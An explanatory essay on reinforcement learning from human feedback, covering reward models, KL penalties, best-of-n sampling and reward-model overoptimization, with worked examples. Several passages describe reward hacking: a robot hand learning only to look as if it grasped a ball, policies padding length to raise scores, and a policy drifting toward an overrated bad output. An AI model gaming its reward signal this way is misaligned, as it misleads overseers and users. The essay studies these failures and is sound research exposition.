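# Can reward models replace human preference labels during reinforcement learning?

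## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, now usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for how good a summary is, but most readers can pick the better of two summaries of the same text. A record of which of two outputs for the same prompt a judge prefers is called a preference label. Researchers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that predicts the judge's preference. They then train the model they want to improve to produce outputs that score well. This model is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

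Turning human preferences into a training signal predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing short video clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models. Two later OpenAI papers gave the method its familiar form. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used much the same steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions.

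### One post, two summaries

One post in the Reddit data comes from a vet assistant whose dogs have fleas. Every treatment has failed except a drug called Comfortis, and the writer has read that some dogs react badly to it. A model wrote two summaries of the post. In Summary A, the fleas are becoming resistant to most products, "including Comfortis", and the writer asks for something safe that lasts. In Summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the writer wants to hear from people who know the drug.

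Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, then compare the two summaries and rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. Suppose the labeler here picks B because A misreports the one drug that works. The reward model's training uses only the fact that the labeler picked B, not the reason or the confidence rating.

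The reward model starts out as a language model. Engineers replace its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-word probabilities, with a small layer that turns that state into a single number, the score. The score is meaningless until the model is trained on human preference labels, and that training requires a formula that connects scores to choices.

### From choices to scores

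Nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives Summary A a score of 1.2 and Summary B a score of 0.2. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is $e^{1.2} / (e^{1.2} + e^{0.2})$, or about 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result, because only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often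 one beats the other.

The formula predicts a probability because people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues show two summaries of a post about wedding-dress shopping, where four labelers chose one and three chose the other. The gap that best fits this split is about 0.29. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The formula does lose some information, because a pair that divides people into two camps with firm, opposite views gets the same small gap as a pair that nobody cares about either way.

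To fit the scores, engineers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model predicted the label badly:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output the person preferred, $y_l$ the one the person rejected, $r_\theta$ the reward model's score, and $\theta$ the reward model's adjustable numbers. Training averages this loss over all the labels. In the flea example, the person picked B, which the model had given only a 27% chance, so the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. If the person had picked A, the loss would have been 0.31. A less expected choice also produces a stronger push on the gap between the two scores. The push equals the probability the model gave the rejected output, so it is 0.73 when the person picks B and 0.27 when the person picks A.

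The update raises B's score and lowers A's. It also changes the scores of summaries that no labeler has seen, because the same parameters produce every score. The rest of the pipeline relies on this generalisation. For example, with enough labels of this kind, a summary that misreports a drug should score lower even when the post is about cats and a different drug.

Labelers can rank several outputs at once instead of comparing two at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine outputs for each prompt, so each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs.

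### From scores to a better policy

From this point, no person judges the summaries. The policy receives a post and writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. PPO makes outputs that scored better than expected more likely and outputs that scored worse less likely, and it limits how much any one update can change the policy. If the policy writes another summary saying that Comfortis has stopped working, and the reward model gives it a low score, the word choices that produced it become somewhat less likely.

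The policy does not maximise the bare score. Its objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\; E_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \,\right].$$

$E$ is the average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and outputs $y$ that the policy generates for them. $\pi_\phi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\phi$ generates $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the frozen starting model. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to generate a certain summary, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the main Reddit runs, the penalty lowers the summary's score by 0.23. InstructGPT's runs used $\beta = 0.02$.

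Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\phi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The divergence between the two models is zero when they give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely at the start. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model ends up always giving the same output, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this model.

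According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are less trustworthy for outputs that differ more from its training data, and the run can reach overoptimization, where the scores keep rising while the outputs get worse.

In practice the policy still moves fairly far from its starting point. The larger Reddit policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, finished at a divergence of 14. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty averages 0.7 points, so the change improved the objective only if it raised the average score by more than 0.7, a gap that corresponds to a 67% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Much larger shifts are possible under this objective. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues,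 2024) restates its exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, if one output scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion.

### Best-of-n

There is a simpler way to use the scores, which needs no further training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and only the highest-scoring one goes to the user. The model's parameters never change, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy, with its own divergence from the starting model. The usual formula for that divergence is

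$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from placing every possible output on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of outputs it beats. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ draws lands below a point $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the best draw is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as a single draw to land at $u$. The formula is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the places where the best draw lands.

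In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model grows slowly with n. It is 1.2 nats for the best of 8, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 5.2 for the best of 512. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to the best of 60,000, which has a divergence of about 10.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In the model with two equally likely outputs, the formula gives 1.20 for the best of 8, but the true figure is 0.67 and the maximum possible is 0.69. The error arises when the same output appears more than once among the $n$ draws. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is close for them as long as $n$ is not enormous.

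KL divergence works well for comparing the amount of optimisation within one method, but poorly for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that when outputs from the two methods had the same average score, labelers judged them about equally good, but the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

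### Why people cannot score every sample

In principle, a person could score each output as the policy produces it, with no reward model. Christiano and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. Using a reward model meant that people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, which kept the human time for each experiment between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

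Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. Labelers in the Reddit project spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons. A single reinforcement learning run then used a million episodes, each with one summary and one score. Judging those summaries in pairs would take people 500,000 comparisons, nearly eight times the whole dataset, and those labels would serve only one run at one setting of $\beta$. Similarly, people ranked outputs for 33,207 training prompts for InstructGPT, while each reinforcement learning run had 256,000 episodes.

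Speed may be a worse obstacle than money. The policy cannot update again until the current batch is scored. A training run for the smaller Reddit model used about 1,950 batches of 512 summaries each. At one hour per batch, labelers working around the clock would need 81 days to score them.

Commercial labelling is much slower than that. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert writes that vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and that a small contract costs around $500,000. He says many new teams skip human data and use an off-the-shelf reward model or AI feedback, meaning labels or scores from a language model that follows written instructions.

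### Three uses of a trained reward model

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores samples as the policy trains, and each score is used for one round of updates and then discarded. Best-of-n also uses scores only once, to pick the highest-scoring sample. But engineers can also save the reward model's outputs and train on them later, and the results depend on which model they train.

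A reward model can label new preference pairs for training a policy. It scores two new outputs for the same prompt, and the higher-scoring one goes into a dataset as the preferred output, just as if a person had chosen it. This record is called a pseudo-label. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes work that selects pairs with reward models and then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate scoring step. A simple pseudo-label omits the size of the score difference. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 produce the same record as scores of 1.2 and 1.1, although under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person would agree with the label is 73% for the first pair and 52% for the second.

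Researchers can also train another reward model on a reward model's labels. Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did the same in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter labeller and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In both experiments, the large model stood in for human labellers, so its labels were correct by definition, and the researchers could check the small models against it as often as they liked without hiring anyone.

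A company that labels data this way for a real product has no such guarantee. Its labelling model is an approximation fitted to a limited number of human choices. The next reward model learns that model's mistakes along with the preferences, and those mistakes affect the scores of every policy trained against the new model.

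## The argument that reward models already automate labelling

Every RLHF run already relies on a model's scores for outputs that no person has read. That fact supports a simple argument for handing over more of the labelling:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a judgment on every fresh sample that the policy produces.
2. The reward model supplies almost all of those judgments.
3. People nonetheless prefer the policies that result.
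4. Nothing in principle separates the judgments that developers have already delegated from those they still ask of people.

If all of this holds, a developer who trusts the reward model with 99 judgments in 100 has no reason in principle not to delegate more. The decision depends only on how reliable the model's scores are.

The least disputed part of the argument is that reinforcement learning needs something to score every sample. A developer can avoid this requirement by giving up reinforcement learning. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list several supervised methods with results competitive with RLHF.

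### What people saw in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots and Atari games give the clearest early counts of what people judged and what the reward model scored. While the policy acted and learned from the reward model's predictions, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model kept retraining on their answers. The policy never received the game's real score, and the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displayed it so that the reward model could not read it.

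The researchers collected 700 human comparisons for each of the eight robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of the seven Atari games. They also trained behaviours that had no existing score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a driving agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

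The reward model scored all 50 million timesteps of an Atari run, while people saw at most 275,000 of them, or about 0.55%, in 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-timestep clips. At 15 timesteps per second, the agent played for around 926 hours and people watched about five of them.

Software judged most of the comparisons, and it also chose which ones people judged in those five hours. The researchers trained three reward models on different draws from the labels, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks, this selection did worse than picking pairs at random. The researchers also asked for labels more often early in training. The first 500 Atari comparisons showed an untrained agent, and by the end of a run the planned rate of labelling had fallen to about an eleventh of its initial level.

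On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. On most Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels computed from the real score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. These results deserve some caution because each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and an author did the comparing for two of the robotics tasks.

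Christiano and colleagues estimated that the reward model cut human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. For an Atari run, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and labour about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the labels further.

### What people ranked for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT (2022), the reward model's share of the judging depends a good deal on what is counted. If we count outputs, people judged between about 133,000 and 299,000, at four to nine for each of the 33,207 labelled prompts, while the reward model scored 256,000 in one reinforcement learning run. By this count, people and the reward model did about the same amount of judging, which hardly supports the claim that the model does almost all of it.

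But Ouyang and colleagues used the labels for more than one run. They trained policies of three sizes with a single reward model, each with and without some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. That makes at least six runs and more than 1.5 million scored outputs. If each ranked output counts as one judgment, people supplied between 8% and 16% of the project's judgments.

People supplied no labels during a run. The policy generated about eight outputs for each of 31,144 customer prompts, and the prompt set had no human labels. People judged those outputs only indirectly, through the reward model.

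The researchers also used the reward model for choices outside reinforcement learning. They used reward scores to choose which version of their supervised model to keep, because those scores predicted human preferences better than the standard measure of fit did. They chose the best versions of two rival models in the same way. Two of the researchers also spent an hour each writing introductory prompts for GPT-3, and the best prompt was chosen by reward score. People could have made any of these choices, but it is hard to find a principle that would have required people to make them. Cost and convenience explain well enough how the work was divided between people and the reward model.

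### Does a reward model judge anything?

One objection to the counts is that the reward model gets credit for work done by people. A teacher can write an answer key and have a machine mark a thousand exams against it, but every mark still depends on the teacher's key. In the same way, a reward model extends human judgments to new outputs and makes none of its own. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about feedback from prompted AI systems: those systems learned from human-generated data, and humans write the prompts and decide how to use the answers.

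This is correct about where the standard comes from, but the argument for automation doesn't require the reward model to originate anything. A school that buys a marking machine still needs the teacher, but it needs far fewer markers. The claim that labelling is already partly automated is about how much human work each judgment takes, and that amount has clearly fallen.

A reward model also does more than an answer key, because it can make finer judgments than the labels it was trained on. In the robotics tasks, each label compared whole clips of 15 to 60 timesteps, but the reward model assigned a separate reward to each timestep. Policies trained with a reward model that had learned from 1,400 labels computed from the true reward did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because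 it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

The scores were still inferred from the human labels. An answer key leaves answers it doesn't cover unmarked, but a reward model scores an output even when the labels contain no evidence about some feature of it. In that case, the score is a guess about what people would say.

### Who prefers the resulting policies?

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. These figures overstate the reward model's contribution, because InstructGPT was also trained on nearly 13,000 demonstrations. A better test compares InstructGPT with a model trained on the demonstrations but without the reward model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time, so the reward model's scores seem to have improved the policy a lot.

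The judges resembled the people who had supplied the labels, so the results may have depended on these particular people. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their agreement with the researchers' own rankings. To check for this dependence, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models' accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out.

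So the reward model had learned more than the quirks of individual labelers, but the new contractors came from the same vendors and did the same kind of paid task. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on their labelers' preferences and also on their own, since they wrote the labelling instructions and settled the edge cases. They do not claim that either group is the right source of preferences.

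Casper and colleagues raise a deeper problem with tests of this kind. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the outputs. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so an output that wrongly impressed the labelers will probably impress the evaluators too.

InstructGPT's results include a mild case of human labelers' preferences failing to reflect a change in ability. Reinforcement learning made the models worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in GPT-3's original training text reversed much of this decline, but labelers' preferences barely changed. This is probably because customers seldom asked for anything like those tests, so the labelers had few chances to notice the difference.

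However, labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. The policy therefore did well under different priorities from those the reward model had learned. The 2017 experiments avoid the problem because they measured success by the real game score rather than by human approval. That check exists only for tasks with a known score, which do not need human feedback. For open-ended writing, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that people similar to the labelers, working under similar instructions, prefer the policies.

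### Scoring far from the labels

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no principle separates delegated judgments from the rest, and this claim is the easiest to doubt. If a reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons between ordinary summaries, it can score another one by interpolating between known cases. Scoring a kind of text that none of its labelers saw may be a different task, even though the model returns a number in both cases.

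Christiano and colleagues tested something close to this. In one version of their experiments, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training, when the agent was still playing badly, then trained the agent on the resulting reward model. The labels were synthetic and came from the game's true score, so they contained no human error. This version used about as many labels as the normal runs and differed only in when they were collected.

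The results were poor. In Pong, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent and loses a point by missing it. The reward model had captured only the need to avoid losing points, and some of the agents trained this way never learned to score. They kept the ball going in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The researchers attribute this to the agent's behaviour changing as it learns, which means a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. The paper does not go into this detail, but an untrained Pong player rarely wins a point, which would explain why this model learned to recognise losing and little else. They concluded more generally that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

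Casper and colleagues warn more generally that when developers train the reward model and then the policy, the reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, and training pushes the policy there. They consider the problem tractable because developers can collect fresh labels during training. Collecting labels too often wastes some of the information in earlier ones, but collecting them too rarely lets the policy drift into regions where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

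They treat a related problem as fundamental, meaning that fully solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Many different reward functions can fit the same set of correct labels, sometimes even with unlimited data. Two reward models could therefore agree on every labelled pair and disagree about everything else, and the labels would give no basis for choosing between them.

InstructGPT is a counterexample to a strict reading of the Pong result, because its reward model stayed fixed throughout each run and labelers still liked the outputs. The Pong agent started from random play and had to change its behaviour much more than InstructGPT's policy did. InstructGPT's policy started out writing much like the supervised models that produced most of the outputs people had ranked, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from that starting point. This suggests that how well a fixed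 reward model works depends on how far the policy's current behaviour is from the behaviour people labelled.

Some alignment researchers would drop the division between near and far. In their view, every reward produces unintended outcomes if it is optimised enough, and a better reward withstands more optimisation before that happens. Human feedback moves the failure point further away. The backflip fits this view, because it was unclear how anyone could write a reward function for it by hand, but a few hundred comparisons produced one good enough for the robot to flip, land upright and do it again. The disagreement is then about whether the failure point can move far enough for the much harder tasks that developers have in mind, and no result on backflips or Pong can settle that.

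If the reward model's reliability limits how much labelling it can take over, people still have to measure that reliability. Casper and colleagues point out that overoptimization is hard to detect during training without human-labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring. The reward model cannot provide this check on itself, because it would only return the score being checked.

They do mention some automatic warning signs, such as the policy's divergence from its starting point or disagreement among several reward models. These can show that the policy is producing unfamiliar outputs, but not that the scores for those outputs are wrong, and several reward models trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake. The check does not require a label on every sample, so much of the labelling can still be automated. But the human share cannot shrink to zero as the reward model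 improves, because without some fresh labels nobody would know that it had improved.

### Where these researchers would keep people

None of these researchers concludes that reward models make people unnecessary. Casper and colleagues accept that a learned reward model is efficient, but think people may need to give rewards directly in some safety-critical situations. They also recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, so that a flaw in the reward model does not pass directly into the finished system.

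In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, stands by his reasons for working on RLHF but rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He thinks the simplest plausible alignment strategies have humans evaluate what a system does, perhaps with AI assistance, and then train the system to do what they rate highly. Simple versions may be unworkable, partly because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. If he is right, even a perfectly reliable reward model would not be enough, because it would reproduce judgments that people were in no position to make.

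Jan Leike co-authored the 2017 paper and co-led OpenAI's alignment team when it produced InstructGPT. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposes automating most of the production of alignment research and having people concentrate on evaluating it, which he claims is a lot easier. He made the same point to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and called it one of his reasons for optimism. His proposal appears to conflict with the automation argument, since reward models have already taken over evaluation.

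But Leike does not expect unaided people to keep up. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said that developers can pay people to give the answers for now, but that this will eventually stop working. He proposes training AI systems to help with the supervision. Another of his talks, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. A person would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but could much more easily check a possible bug that a second model had pointed out.

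That also delegates part of a judgment, but not in the way a reward model does. The second model searches the output and gives the person a specific claim to confirm or reject. A reward model produces a score, such as 1.2, and a person who wants to check that score has to judge the whole output again.

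## What it means for the signal to degrade

Training on a reward model's scores helps only as long as higher-scoring outputs are better. "Better" can mean that people would pick those outputs, that they would still pick them after careful thought, or that the outputs would benefit them. A policy can improve by one of these standards and get worse by another.

### Three gaps

The prediction gap is the difference between the reward model's scores and the labels people would give the policy's new outputs. Suppose the policy that summarises the flea post starts ending every summary with a polite request for advice, and the reward model scores these endings highly. If labelers keep picking summaries without the ending, the reward model has mispredicted their preferences. Researchers can measure this gap by asking people to label the new outputs.

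The judgment gap is the difference between those labels and people's considered judgment. A tired labeler may pick a fluent summary without noticing that it misreports the drug. A reward model that predicts this choice has no prediction gap, but training on its scores still rewards the mistake. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

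In a 2019 language model project, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, according to Stiennon and colleagues. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their own labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Those labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, researchers had poor average agreement with the crowdworkers who supplied its data, according to *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Agreement with researchers is only a rough test of whether labels reflect considered judgment, though, since researchers also make quick comparisons and have their own tastes.

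The interest gap is the difference between what people would choose on reflection and what is good for them. Stiennon and colleagues hoped that learning from preferences would improve on the simple metrics that lead video sites to promote click-bait. They also warned that someone could use the same method to make a model more persuasive, or to make people dependent on it. A person might think carefully about each reply from a chatbot, prefer the flattering ones every time, and be worse off after a year. Comparisons between single replies would probably miss this decline, because no single reply does much harm.

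Most experiments measure only the prediction gap. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because their method cannot detect overoptimization caused by a mismatch between labels and what people intend.

Some prediction gaps don't matter for training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a reward model that scores every output too high by the same amount. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so picking the highest scorer does no damage. Reward hacking is a broader term than overoptimization. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses it for any behaviour that earns reward in a way the people in charge would not endorse, and Wahi notes that such behaviour can be there from the start.

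### Measuring the decline

Stiennon and colleagues had already measured overoptimization with real labelers in 2020. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varied the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting model than others, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' ratings fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the larger policy they finally used.

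This is good evidence that the decline happens with people, but it covers one task and one early reward model. Mapping the curve takes many measurements of small differences, each of which needs a lot of labels. Instead of collecting these labels from people, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold model, which always marked the output it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its labels, and left out two smaller ones that had barely beaten chance.

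They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores so that one point is one standard deviation.

One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n selected these answers:

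| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The highest proxy score never falls as more answers are drawn, because there are more to choose from. The correct answer had the highest proxy score among ten draws, but in a larger draw an incorrect answer about a tornado scored higher. Gold scores for a single question can change abruptly like this, but their average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

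### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues write both curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the average gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimisation improves results at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the losses build up. Both coefficients take different values for the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the KL penalty.

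Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

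The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the round numbers here are illustrative. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when $d = 2$. This is a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 outputs. Picking the best of 22,000 outputs raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, so the developer generates 150 times as many samples and gets worse answers. At $d = 4$, the gain is zero.

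For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 0.90 when the divergence is 20 nats and falls to zero at about 148 nats. In general, best-of-n loses all its gain at four times its peak divergence, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

Both formulas are curve fits that Gao and colleagues chose by trying several and keeping what worked. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. The best-of-n formula is better tested. They settled on it using data up to the best of 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

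### What shifts the peak

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and could be optimised further before those scores fell. The coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from a smaller $\beta$. In the best-of-n illustration, halving $\beta$ alone would double the height of the peak and move it from 4 nats to 16, the point at which the original proxy had lost its entire gain.

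More labels also helped, although the coefficients followed no clean pattern as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as many labels gave a much higher score. Later work has proposed a separate law for how the achievable gain grows with the number of labels.

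There was also weak evidence that a small proxy trained on many labels and a large proxy trained on few are equally robust if they predict held-out labels equally well. If so, developers could judge robustness from a test they already run.

The policy's size made little difference to how the signal degraded, though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so their result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

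RLHF systems rely on the KL penalty, but in these experiments it worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty can therefore keep a run from going past the peak gold score, but it did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues suspect that this finding depends on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

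### Why selecting high scores goes wrong

An output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so selecting the highest-scoring outputs favors both kinds.

The simplest version involves only random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of an output with proxy score $s$ is then

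$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}.$$

If quality and error have equal variance, an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so scores exaggerate the gain by a factor of two. But an output that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 2. This kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but never harmful, so it cannot explain why quality would start to fall as optimisation continues.

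For the signal to degrade, the reward model's errors must get worse as its scores rise. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training will push the policy towards lengths where this is false. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias like this. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Such a bias does limited harm among ordinary summaries, but a policy trained on the reward model's scores can keep adding words to raise them.

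*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which the whole curve can be calculated. A model has three possible outputs. Two are common, with a 49% chance each, and people find them acceptable 90% and 60% of the time. The third is rare, at 2%, and acceptable only 40% of the time. The reward is a mixture, 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature. Suppose the irrelevant feature is worth 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest score. Applying the exact solution of the RLHF objective at two strengths of the KL penalty gives:

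| Policy | Share of the worst output | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Penalty of 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, optimisation mostly shifts probability from the common, mediocre output to the good one, and people are happier. Once the mediocre output is nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to produce the overrated output more often. The reward model is the same in both rows. Its scores correlate positively with acceptability under the starting model, so it would have looked useful in a test on ordinary outputs.

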